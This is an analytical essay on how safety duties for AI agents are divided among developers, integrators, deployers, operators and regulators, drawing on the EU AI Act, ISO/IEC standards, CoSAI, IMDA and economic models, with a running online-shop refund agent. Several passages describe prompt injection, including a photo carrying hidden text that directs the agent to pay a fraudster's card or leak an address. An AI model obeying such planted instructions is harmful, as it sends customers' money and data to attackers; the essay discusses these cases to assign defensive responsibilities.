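# Stakeholder roles in AI safety requirements and who must verify what

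## Roles, requirements and evidence

A safety requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) is a condition an AI system must meet, or an action someone must take, to keep the risk of harm acceptable. Several organisations are usually involved in one system, so laws, standards and contracts divide the requirements among roles such as developer, deployer and regulator. This division is hardest to get right for AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal using tools such as software, accounts or devices. One company trains the model, another may build the agent around it, and a third deploys it.

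Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds and finds that it has been sending money to the wrong customers. Who should have tested for that? The company that trained the model says it tested the model and didn't know about the shop. The company that built the agent says it delivered a working product, which the shop then set up in its own way. The payment company says its refund function paid out as instructed. The shop says it bought a product and that the seller should have tested it.

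In *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government body, described a dispute over who is responsible for an AI tool. Developers say the buyer must use it correctly, while buyers say the developer must make it work. CDEI thought both might be responsible in practice, and that regulators had not yet given the guidance to settle the question. Five years later, in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, was still complaining of a "finger-pointing cycle" after incidents. Much of the trouble arises because the word "testing" covers several different jobs.

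### The supply chain of an agent

The World Economic Forum (2025) describes agents as systems that combine one or more models with tools, memory, feedback loops and interactions with users.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent software combines this message with the shop's instructions (refund within 30 days, only to the original card), a description of the available tools, and anything in the agent's memory about the customer, and sends it all to the model. The model returns a request to call the refund tool with an order number and amount. The agent software may or may not check that request before passing it to the payment company's tool, which moves the money. The result goes back to the model, which drafts a reply to the customer.

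The mistake can enter at any of these points. The model may confuse two order numbers. The agent software may keep one customer's details in memory while it serves the next. The refund tool may accept an order number without checking that it belongs to the person asking. The shop may have loaded an out-of-date customer list. Every company in the chain could test its own part and still miss the fault, because some faults appear only when the parts work together.

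Real chains are often longer. CoSAI distinguishes eight kinds of actor, including data providers, cloud platforms and firms that host other people's models. An agent's chain has at least five links: model, agent software, tools, deployer and user.

### Requirements, evidence and checking

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define "requirement" broadly. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation manages its AI, defines it as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory" (ISO/IEC, 2023). The shop had trouble with an implied requirement, because it expected the seller to have tested the agent and nobody wrote that down. A safety requirement is much more useful when it is explicit, such as "the agent sends a refund only to the card that paid for the order".

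The duty holder is the person or organisation that must meet the requirement. For the card rule, that could be the agent builder. Evidence is whatever lets someone else judge whether the duty holder has met the requirement, such as a log of which card received the money in each of a thousand trial refunds.

Verification means checking a system or a duty holder against a stated requirement, for example by going through the thousand trial refunds and comparing the cards. Validation means checking that the system does what is needed where it will be used. Somebody watching the agent deal with the shop's real customers, for example, finds that some paid with gift vouchers and have no card. The agent can pass verification and still fail validation, because the requirement didn't cover vouchers.

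Verification and validation both start before release, and validation continues afterwards. The life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, has a verification and validation stage before deployment and a separate "continuous validation" stage during use (ISO/IEC, 2022). The framework for agentic AI from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) follows a similar order. It recommends that organisations test an agent's accuracy, policy adherence and tool use before deployment, then release it gradually and keep monitoring it, because nobody can foresee every risk of an agent that interacts with a changing environment.

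Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" to mean trying out a model on data held back from training, usually to choose between versions of it. A model developer who reports good validation results may mean only this, and the shop can learn almost nothing about its refunds from those results.

Checks also differ in who carries them out. The maker carries out a first-party check, so the agent builder runs the trial refunds itself. The customer carries out a second-party check, so the shop runs the trials before it signs the contract. A body independent of both carries out a third-party check, such as a testing laboratory with no stake in the sale. ISO/IEC class an audit as internal even when an outside firm carries it out on the organisation's behalf, so "an outside firm audited us" can describe a first-party check.

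### Doing the work, answering for it, paying for it

People switch between three meanings of "responsible", often while arguing about blame. Someone who has the task does the work. Someone who is answerable must make sure the work gets done and explain themselves if it doesn't. If someone is liable, the law can make them pay damages.

The party that does the testing, the party answerable for its quality and the party liable to a customer can all be different. If the agent builder hires a testing firm, the builder remains answerable for whether the testing was any good. A customer who never got her money will most likely pursue the shop, which may be liable to her even though it neither built nor tested the agent.

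The European Union's 2024 law on AI, the EU AI Act, clearly separates the first two meanings. Its main duty holder is the "provider", a term that covers any company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (Fabiano, 2025) explains that the role depends on whose name the system carries, so a company cannot avoid it by outsourcing the programming. For liability, CoSAI gives the example of an airline whose chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy. A Canadian court held the airline responsible and made it pay the customer $812.02.

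CoSAI's remedy for finger-pointing is a rule that every activity should have exactly one accountable party. They illustrate it with a prompt injection, an attack in which someone feeds a chatbot text that overrides its instructions, here to extract personal data from a connected database. Four parties then answer for four different things:

- The model provider answers for how easily such text can sway the base model, and for documenting known weaknesses.
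- The cloud platform answers for the isolation between its tenants that limits how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation answers for having classified the data, for deciding which of it the chatbot could reach, and for having a plan for incidents.

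This is a good rule, but it works only if each activity is small enough to have one owner, such as "Check that the refund tool rejects an order number belonging to someone else" rather than "Test the agent". CoSAI does not quite follow the rule itself. For safety controls around an agent's use of tools, it gives the supplier of the agent framework "primary" responsibility and the application developer "supporting" responsibility. Perhaps "supporting" means doing a task without being answerable for it, but the label leaves room for argument about the same controls that were at issue when the shop's money went astray.

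### The roles and their names

We can start with six roles. A developer designs and builds a model or a component. An integrator combines components from several developers into a working system. For an agent, the integrator is the agent builder. An operator runs the system day to day. A maintainer monitors, repairs, updates and retires it. A user gives the system tasks or receives its service. A regulator is a public body that sets, certifies or enforces requirements.

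This list omits the deployer, the role that most laws address. A deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, which Fabiano reads as the power to decide whether, when and how to use it. In the refund case, the deployer is the shop. Its role falls between that of the integrator, who hands over a working agent, and that of the operator, who keeps the agent running and may be the shop's own staff or a contractor. The definitions in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also count an organisation that uses AI only internally as a deployer.

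The six roles also leave out the people a system affects. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) gives the example of automated passport control, where the immigration officer who oversees the gate is the user and the passenger walking through it is the "AI subject". The border authority would be the deployer. In the shop, the subject is the customer whose refund went to a stranger, and she may never have messaged the agent.

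Two other sets of terms are common. The EU AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer". ISO/IEC 22989 has six categories: producers build AI, providers offer products or services that use it, customers buy or use those products or services, partners supply parts or services without controlling the whole, subjects are affected by it, and relevant authorities make and enforce the rules. These terms correspond roughly as follows.

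| Role | In the refund case | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 22989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Company that trained the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Producer |
| Developer of a tool | Payment company | Usually a supplier to the provider | Partner |
| Integrator | Agent builder | Provider of the AI system | Provider to the shop, customer of the model developer |
| Deployer | Shop | Deployer | Customer; also provider if the agent is part of its own service |
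| Operator | Shop's support team | Usually part of the deployer | "AI operator", under producer |
| Maintainer | Agent builder, under a support contract | No separate role | Producer or partner |
| User | Person asking for a refund | No separate role | Customer |
| Regulator | Public authority | Market surveillance authorities, European Commission | Relevant authority |
| Affected person | Customer who lost the refund | No duties | Subject |

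In the European column, an agent builder can be a provider even if it has trained nothing. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) classifies a company that wraps existing AI software in its own product and offers it as a provider. The guide also generally treats a company as a provider if it runs a language model on its own servers, even if the model is unmodified and only its own employees use it. That reading is debatable, because such a company also looks very much like a deployer.

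Under ISO 42001, the agent builder has two roles at once. *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024), by the certification firm Schellman, gives the example of a firm that buys access to OpenAI's models. That firm is OpenAI's customer, and it also becomes a provider when it builds the models into a service for its own clients.

"Deployer" is the term whose meaning differs most between the vocabularies. ISO/IEC 42001 lists "AI deployers" among the producers, with designers and testers. The consultancy risk3sixty, which compared the standard with the EU AI Act, finds that the Act's deployer generally corresponds to the ISO user, who is on the customer's side of the sale. The same word can therefore mean the people who install a system or the organisation that bought it. "Partner" is nearly as ambiguous. Pivot Point Security (2025), another consultancy, counts integrators,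 data providers, evaluators and auditors as partners, so the term covers some of those who build a system and some of those who check it.

"Regulator" can mean several bodies. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) distinguishes three under the EU AI Act: the national authority that monitors the market, the "notified body" that checks whether a system and its developer conform, and the European Commission, which influences how the law is implemented.

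"Operator" has three common meanings. In ordinary speech it is whoever runs the service. In the EU AI Act it covers nearly everyone with duties in the supply chain, whom *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) lists as the provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. AI companies such as Anthropic use it for a business that builds on their model. Depending on the meaning, "The operator must keep the logs" could apply to the shop's support team, to the shop and the agent builder together, or to the agent builder alone. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports a fourth use, from a paper by UK regulators, in which "operator" is a level of autonomy for an agent that handles a bounded workflow from start to finish once someone has authorised it. The plain meaning, whoever runs the system day to day, is the safest one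 to assume unless a particular law or company policy is under discussion.

According to Holistic AI's *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available*, ISO/IEC 22989 expressly allows one organisation to hold several roles. For example, a shop that builds its own refund agent on a rented model is the agent's integrator, deployer, operator and maintainer. This avoids disputes over who should have tested the agent, but it also removes the check of having a separate customer test the finished agent before accepting it.

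An AI system does not fit the definitions of the parties that carry duties. A provider or deployer under the EU AI Act is a natural or legal person, a public authority, an agency or another body, and an organisation in ISO/IEC 42001 is a person or a group of people. An AI agent can still be given a task. The shop might add a second agent to review the first one's refunds, and that may well catch mistakes, but a company is still responsible for the quality of the reviews.

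## Why safety duties are divided among roles

Three common grounds for giving a party a safety duty are that it controls the cause of the harm, has the information needed to foresee it, or can prevent it more cheaply than anyone else. All three usually apply to the manufacturer of a simple product, but with an AI agent each can apply to a different company.

### Control, information and cost

Control and information also matter to responsibility outside the law. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson, a political theorist, starts from the standard view that people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. On this view, a company has an excuse if it couldn't have changed the model or couldn't have known about the fault. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so a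 company can't escape a duty by declining to look for faults.

The third reason comes from the economics of law, where the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the "cheapest cost avoider" a central idea. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) uses it to decide who should bear strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness. Under the older Learned Hand test, a court asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the accidents it would have prevented. Under the paper's test, the court asks only which party was best placed to make that comparison and act on it, and that party bears the loss.

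The cheapest avoider may have done nothing wrong. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* gives the example of a factory that pollutes the air around a household. The factory's owner knows most about how it runs and can change it, so the duty usually falls on the owner. But if moving the household would cost less than cleaning up the factory, then under this theory the household should move.

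Suppose a fraudster sends the shop's refund agent a photo of a broken kettle, with a faint written instruction in the picture to pay the refund to a different card. The model developer has the most control over the cause, since it can train the model to ignore instructions hidden in pictures. The shop has the information, because it knows its customers and hears their complaints first. The payment company can prevent the loss most easily, by refusing to send a refund to any card except the one used for the purchase, a check that might take a few lines of code.

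It makes sense to hold the payment company responsible for checking the card, but this covers only one kind of loss. The next photo may contain instructions for the agent to reveal another customer's address, which the card check wouldn't prevent, so the developer still needs a duty to make the model harder to fool. The shop's information is the easiest of these things to transfer. The shop can't retrain the model, but it can send its complaints to the developer in an afternoon.

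Commentators disagree about who is the cheapest avoider of AI harms. Lawfare published an argument that it is generally the developer of the agent or system, who chooses the training data, design and safeguards and can spread their cost through the price. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that a securities firm using a generic AI model could avoid breaches of securities law more cheaply than the model's developer, partly because the firm has a compliance team. Both could easily be right, because they address different harms.

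In *The Economics of Strict Liability*, Rizzo doubts that courts can identify which party could avoid an accident at lower cost while technology is changing, and prefers strict liability because it doesn't require them to. A lawmaker who assigns duties in advance has to make much the same judgment, with less evidence than a court has after an accident. This is a good reason to review the duties as agents change, though someone still has to assign them initially.

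### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) described how hard it is to hold governments to account when so many officials contribute to a decision that it is unclear which of them is responsible. He called this the problem of many hands, and it applies just as well to a supply chain.

AI agents increase the number of parties that contribute to an outcome and make their contributions harder to trace. *Acting with AI* (2026) compares a user who asks a model to draft an email with one who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The first user can read the draft and decide whether to send it. The second may see nothing until the agent has searched several airlines, entered the payment details and bought the ticket. Neither that user nor the developer may be able to follow all the steps the agent took.

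After an accident, each party can have a true excuse, and if we accept them all, nobody is responsible. Suppose the model developer never warned anyone about text hidden in pictures, and the shop never read the developer's documentation. The developer can say that a warning would have made no difference because the shop wouldn't have read it, and the shop can say that reading the documentation would have made no difference because it contained no warning.

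Thompson rejects this kind of excuse for that reason. He proposes counting an action or omission as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient cause been present. By that test, the missing warning and the unread documentation are both causes. He also recommends describing the failure narrowly, because investigators have a better chance of finding out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling an oil well than who caused "the environmental harm" of the resulting spill.

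For the future, Thompson would appoint overseers to find and correct faults in how an organisation works. They need both independence and inside knowledge, which tend to conflict because people often learn how an organisation really works by being close to those inside it. He admits the irony that his solution to the problem of many hands adds more people, with more precisely defined responsibilities.

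Thompson writes mostly about individuals inside organisations. A chain of separate companies is a harder case because no common boss can appoint an overseer. The companies have to agree on one by contract, or a law has to require one.

### Moral hazard in teams

If the companies agreed to share any losses, each would have a reason to be careful, but that reason might be too weak.

Suppose the refund agent causes expected harm of 100 a year. The developer can spend 30 on a precaution that cuts this by 40, and the deployer can spend 30 on a different one that cuts it by another 40. Both precautions are worth taking because each prevents more harm than it costs.

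| Arrangement | Who spends | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They split the loss equally | Neither | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One party bears the whole loss | That party | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Each has its own enforced duty | Both | 60 | 20 | 80 |

If two companies split the loss equally, a company that spends 30 reduces the total harm by 40 but its own share by only 20, so neither spends. If one company bears the whole loss, it saves the full 40, so it spends the money. The other company bears none of the loss, so it does nothing. Spending is worthwhile only for a company that bears at least three-quarters of the loss, and two companies can't both bear that much.

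The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). "Moral hazard" here means that people take less care when others bear part of the consequences. In his model, team members share what they produce and can see the total but not one another's effort. He showed that if they always divide exactly the total among themselves, no way of dividing it leads everyone to put in the efficient amount of effort.

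*Moral hazard in teams*, lecture notes by Border (2004), explains why members of a team that shares its output have a reason to slack. Slacking is deterred only if the slacker's pay falls by at least the value of the effort saved. Nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay has to fall by that much. In a team of five, total pay would have to fall by about five times the value of the lost output. But the members share exactly what they produce, so total pay falls only by the value of the lost output.

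One solution is to let the payments differ from the total. In Border's version, each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short, which leaves some money unpaid. The refund agent could similarly charge each company for the full remaining harm, with one payment going to the victims and the other to the state. Each company would then save 40 by spending 30, so both would spend. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that schemes of this kind don't generally work when members are risk-averse. A small shop that one large bill could bankrupt is likely to be very risk-averse.

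Another solution is to measure more than the total. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that efficient sharing is almost always possible with enough separate measures of the output. For two companies that each make one choice, the paper's condition requires at least three measures. The shop could, for instance, separately count refunds sent to the wrong card, refunds of the wrong amount and leaked addresses, because each count gives different evidence about who was careless.

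Enforcing a duty goes further because it means examining directly what each company did. Holmström's *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016) gives the rule that extra evidence is worth using in a contract only if it adds information about what the person did. His example is insurance against break-ins. A break-in is evidence about the owner's precautions, but the size of the loss adds nothing if those precautions don't affect how much the burglar takes. By the same rule, a record of the agent builder's tests is worth having even when everyone already knows how much money went missing.

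The 80 in the last row of the table depends above all on somebody detecting breaches. Economists often assume that breaches will be detected. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, for example, assumes for simplicity that courts can easily tell whether a party took due care. Suppose instead that inspectors catch one breach in ten. A company that bears half the loss is 10 worse off if it takes the precaution, so the fine has to exceed 100 to make the precaution worthwhile. If the company bears none of the loss, the fine has to exceed 300.

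Separate duties save only 10 compared with making one company bear the whole loss, so they aren't worth having if inspections cost more than that. The example assumes that the two precautions prevent different accidents. If they prevented the same ones, the second would cost 30 and achieve nothing, and the total would rise to 120. The example also assumes that the companies can't make a deal. Otherwise, a developer that bore the whole loss would pay the deployer 30 to prevent harm of 40, provided it could check that the deployer had taken the precaution.

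AI agents may make detection harder. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and enforcement might not be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. This is a serious problem for a duty such as "review every refund", but less so for one such as "run these thousand trial refunds before release and keep the results", because an inspector can check what the company did without interpreting the agent's decisions.

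### When a weak rule lowers safety

Dividing duties badly can make a system less safe even if everyone obeys the law. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, showed this with a mathematical model of two companies and a regulator. The "generalist" develops a general-purpose AI model. The "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, as an agent builder might. They act in a fixed order:

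1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The companies bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist raises the technology's safety from zero to a level of its choice, or walks away.
4. The specialist raises the safety further, or walks away.
5. The companies sell the product and split the revenue. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

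In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue is proportional to it. Each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The generalist brings safety to level *g*, and the specialist then raises it to *s*. If the constants for cost and revenue are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, the generalist's profit is *s*/2 − *g*² and the specialist's is *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)².

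With no rules, each company adds 0.25 to safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.40. The rule lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.40, because the generalist now knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 whatever happens. The generalist can invest nothing, take half the revenue, and earn 0.20, which is slightly more than before. The specialist has to pay for all the safety, and its profit falls to 0.04. It stays because it would earn nothing if it left.

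In Laufer and colleagues' example, the companies also bargain over the split, and a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that gives both companies a share, some floor lowers safety. By their formulas, floors between 0.375 and 0.50 do so when the shares are equal. A floor of 0.50 or more can't lower safety, because it guarantees at least the original 0.50.

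The table applies their formulas to several rules, with the revenue always split equally.

| Minimum safety level | Generalist's level | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the generalist | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
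| 0.50 for the generalist, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last rule doubles safety and makes both companies richer than they were without rules. If they had chosen the same levels voluntarily, the specialist would have gained by cutting its investment at the last moment, and the generalist knew that. Regulation lets each rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

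A strict rule for the specialist alone achieves the same level of safety, so the problem comes from rules that are both weak and applied to only one party. But the strict rule leaves the specialist with no profit, and a real company in that position would probably demand a larger share or find another business.

Three assumptions may limit how far this applies to real AI companies. The model assumes strict compliance, which regulators struggle to get. It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. If they paid only for performance, the companies would have little reason to invest in safety, and a weak rule would have little to undermine. Finally, the model assumes that the generalist isn't liable for accidents. Liability might stop the generalist from cutting its investment to zero.

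The assumption that matters most for agents is that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out. An agent builder can filter pictures and restrict what the agent may do, but it can't retrain a model it only rents. When making up the difference is very expensive, the generalist has to do most of the work itself or lose the sale, so it is less able to free-ride.

The exact shape of the costs matters less, since Laufer and colleagues expect almost the same proof to work if costs rise with the cube of safety or a higher power. They also solved nearly 50,000 games in which the companies chose performance as well as safety, and backfiring again appeared when the floor was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist. These results are theoretical and include no data on how companies have responded to actual rules. They are a good reason to be suspicious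 of a weak rule for deployers alone, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how large the effect would be.

### Regulating developers or deployers

The case for regulating mainly deployers is that harm depends on use. The same model can check grammar or screen patients for a disease, and a fault that is a nuisance in grammar checking could be fatal in screening. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, gathers public comments on the question. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told the agency to focus on "operators" (deployers) because they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. The Center for Democracy & Technology added that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves once people use it in a particular setting.

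Rules for deployers can also reach developers indirectly. AI Singapore, a research programme, held a roundtable on the question in October 2023 with people from industry, government and universities. The roundtable's report, *Responsibility For AI* (Norhashim, 2023), notes that banks are directly liable for failures of their AI systems, which prompts them to negotiate specific terms with developers. The roundtable also discussed "take it or leave it" contracts where there are few developers to choose from. A small online shop should expect this kind of contract because it is a less valuable customer than a bank.

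Those who would regulate mainly developers argue that only developers can change the model. If a thousand shops rent a model that obeys text hidden in pictures, the developer can fix the fault once for all of them, so that each shop doesn't have to discover it and work around it. Developers also know things that nobody else does, which is one of the main reasons commenters gave NTIA for holding them accountable. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, argued that testing a model only under the terms of its intended deployment isn't enough. It wanted testers to try to draw out dangerous behaviour, including by fine-tuning the model (training it further), which few shops could do.

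Much of the roundtable discussion relied on analogies. If a developer is like a supplier of raw materials, its liability for particular uses should be limited. But if it is like a manufacturer of components, consumers might be able to trace a fault back to it. Norhashim writes that which analogy fits depends on whether the developer's design choices significantly affect how the final product works. For an agent they clearly do, since the model selects which tool to call and what to send to it. The roundtable also compared developers to universities, which aren't responsible for what their graduates do. This comparison is much weaker, because a model, unlike a graduate, can't be sued. Google's charitable arm funded the roundtable, and Google has an interest in how much responsibility developers bear.

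Both sides are persuasive about the failures they have in mind. CoSAI divides the duties for a prompt injection between developers and deployers. Norhashim reports a similar division, in which developers are often best placed to make systemic changes after a systemic failure and deployers are well placed to test against their own sector's standards. NTIA also concluded that both should be accountable, with developers passing on information about intended uses and deployers reporting back on actual effects. Making both responsible is right for the system as a whole, but it brings back the problem of many hands unless each duty also has a named owner.

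Openly released models weaken the argument that only developers can change the model. Others can download these models, retrain them and strip out their safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that open models make it even harder to divide responsibility among the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user. A shop that runs its own copy of such a model has control that it wouldn't have over a rented one, so it has a much weaker excuse for leaving a known fault in place.

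## How three frameworks assign duties for AI agents

Three voluntary frameworks assign duties for AI agents in quite different ways. The Safer Agentic AI Foundations, guidelines from 2024, assign nearly every requirement to every role. Singapore's framework starts with the organisation that deploys the agent, which should make arrangements with everyone else. CoSAI aims to identify a single accountable party for each activity.

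### The Safer Agentic AI Foundations and their forerunner

Hessami and Watson (2024) circulated *Safer Agentic AI Foundations*, an early draft outline, for comment in May 2024. Watson, Hessami and colleagues (2024) followed in September with *Guidelines For Agentic AI Safety Volume 1*, from a working group of 25 experts. They still called it a work in progress.

The core of the guidelines is a table. Each row begins with a goal, which is a broad quality that the agent or the organisation behind it should have. The next column breaks the goal down into requirements, and another marks each requirement as mandatory or recommended. The remaining columns list the duty holders and the evidence that would show they had met the requirement.

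By a first count, the table contains 84 requirements. All of them go to the developer, integrator, operator, maintainer and regulator, and five also go to users, for a total of 425 assignments. A company can learn almost nothing from these about its own share of the work, because the duty-holder column is the same in nearly every row.

Hessami and Watson had already worked on this kind of table for CertifAIEd, an ethics certification programme for AI that dates from 2022 and belongs to IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Hessami was technical editor of the programme's criteria for accountability and transparency, and Watson chaired the group that wrote the transparency criteria. The table below applies one row of IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability*, on random and systematic errors, to the shop's refund agent.

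| Column | Content of the row | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Manage the errors that any AI system will make, including human mistakes during its life cycle | Wrong refunds, and slips such as loading an old customer list |
| Requirement | Show a robust process for handling errors, and measure the quality of the tests, the number of incidents, and the speed of emergency response and repair | Minutes between the first wrong refund and someone switching off the refund tool |
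| Mandatory or recommended | Mandatory | No choice for a system at this level |
| Certification level | High impact | Applies if a risk assessment finds that the agent could harm people's welfare |
| Duty holders | Developer, integrator, operator, maintainer, regulator | Model company, agent builder, shop, support contractor, public authority |
| Required evidence | Test records, incident records, a "red button" procedure, an up-to-date risk matrix, a plan for repairing damage | Results of the trial refunds, a list of wrong payments, instructions for stopping the agent |
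| Score | 1 to 5, with 3 as the usual pass mark | A score of 2 means that the process needs improvement |

This row helps show what good evidence looks like, but it is much less useful for deciding who should produce it. It lists one procedure and five duty holders, whose tasks differ. The agent builder has to make the emergency stop, the shop's staff have to know when to use it, and the model company might have a separate one that cuts off the model. Yet all five could reasonably submit the same document, written by the builder, and each could believe it had done its part.

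The scores have a similar problem. IEEE combines the results for smaller goals into one overall score, and assessors report whether they made any critical findings. A score of 3 is enough in most cases, although high-risk elements may need more. But a single score for the refund agent's error handling could combine the builder's excellent test records with the shop's poor incident records, which would matter most to the shop's customers.

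CertifAIEd recognises end users as stakeholders but gives them no requirements. That seems right for a customer who only wants a refund. The Foundations' five requirements for users make more sense for an employee who gives an agent its tasks, since that person can notice and report problems.

The regulator's place in these tables looks partly accidental. Seven of the eight goals in the accountability criteria include the regulator among the duty holders. The exception is "clarity of operations", which requires the duty holders to specify how and where the system should work. Its list of duty holders ends with a stray comma, as if the letter for the regulator had been omitted by mistake. In IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency*, a goal with the same name requires the same design specifications and manuals, and all four of its requirements include the regulator.

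The transparency criteria are the closest precedent for the Foundations' uniform column. They set 22 requirements under their six positive goals and assign every one to all five roles. Some of this uniformity may come from copying, and probably nobody decided separately for each requirement that the regulator should share the duty. The first row introduces its requirements as "privacy" requirements, although the document is about transparency. Its wording on organisational governance is also nearly identical to that of the accountability criteria, but the transparency criteria apply that requirement from the lowest level of impact and the accountability criteria only at the highest.

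Watson and Hessami's 2026 book *Safer Agentic AI* shares its name with the guidelines and includes a chapter on AI governance. They wrote it for senior technology and business professionals who have to deploy advanced AI, so its readers are mostly on the deployer's side.

### Singapore's framework

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is also written mainly for deployers. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version, and updated it in June. The framework has four dimensions and covers both organisations that build their own agents and those that buy them.

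Organisations should first assess the risks and set limits on the agent. IMDA separates factors that make a failure worse (access to sensitive data, the power to change records, irreversible actions) from those that make it more likely (more autonomy, harder tasks, contact with untrusted outside data). The refund agent has most of these risk factors. It handles customer records, makes payments, and reads messages from strangers.

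Where possible, the shop should build the limits into the system, by blocking a tool instead of instructing the agent not to use it. The software company Dayos, one of IMDA's examples, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically check each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. An engineer must approve the fix for another 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%.

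The second dimension is human accountability. Organisations should allocate responsibilities, decide which actions need a person's approval, and check that people still review those actions carefully. People tend to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while, which IMDA calls automation bias. For example, a shop assistant who has approved 500 refunds in a row may barely check the next one. IMDA therefore suggests monitoring how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

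The remaining two dimensions are responsible use by end users and technical controls, which include testing before release and monitoring afterwards. IMDA treats all four as a cycle, so an organisation that finds an anomaly during monitoring should reassess the risks.

Inside the deploying organisation, IMDA suggests dividing the work among four groups:

- Leaders decide what the agents may be used for and set limits on their access to data.
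- Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and teach people to use them.
- Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and regularly attack the system to find its weaknesses.
- Users follow the organisation's policies, attend training and report faults promptly.

This division suits a bank better than a small online shop, where the same two people might make up all four groups. It still gives the shop a list of jobs, and the shop would probably discover that nobody had thought about the attacks.

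The supply chain IMDA describes outside the organisation includes model developers, platform providers, toolmakers and the companies that build agents, but its advice is mostly for the deployer. The shop should settle in its contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. It should ask what the agent can do, what happens to customers' data, and whether the agent has its own identity and logs its tool calls. If the answers are poor, the shop should find another supplier, build its own agent, or give this one less to do.

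By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that supplier's own system, because their behavior across several systems may not have been thoroughly tested.

A small shop can copy this, since it needs no cooperation from the supplier, but it lacks the negotiating power of a company with 75,000 employees. If every model developer offers the same "take it or leave it" terms, the shop can be accountable for the agent without being able to get the evidence it needs. IMDA's advice then amounts to accepting a less useful agent. That is prudent for the shop, but the fault in the model remains for other customers.

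Most of the framework's duties concerning end users fall on the deployer. Users should know what actions the agent can take, what data it can reach and what they are responsible for. Employees may also need training to supervise agents, and practice in the underlying work so that they don't lose the skill. Outside users, such as the shop's customers, should get enough information to hold the organisation accountable. This seems sensible, because users need to know that an agent can send money in order to be careful about it.

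A case study from the professional services firm PwC Singapore shows how an organisation can divide duties internally. PwC built a system of three agents that retrieves source material and drafts sections of internal reports. IMDA describes four roles in the system's development and use. The use case owner confirms that the system serves a legitimate need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for adequate human oversight. The technology risk team helps assess risks and advises on controls. The AI Factory, PwC's development team, designs and maintains the system and watches for changes in the underlying model. The people who use the drafts check them for accuracy and completeness before relying on them.

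If a draft contains an invented market figure, the reader should have caught it, the AI Factory may need better guardrails, and the use case owner has to explain whether readers had the time and instructions to check such figures. The four parties have clearly different roles, but this is an easy case because the output is a draft, a person reads it before anyone acts on it, and everybody works for the same firm. The case study is evidence that PwC could write down such a division, but it gives no error rates, so it is only weak evidence that the division catches mistakes.

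### CoSAI's layers and kinds of actor

CoSAI has to assign duties across several companies, which is harder. It first arranges the parts of the system in five layers, then identifies the party accountable for each part. Its reasoning is that organisations differ greatly in structure, while any AI system depends on roughly the same layers. The table shows CoSAI's accountable parties for each layer and some of the evidence they should have.

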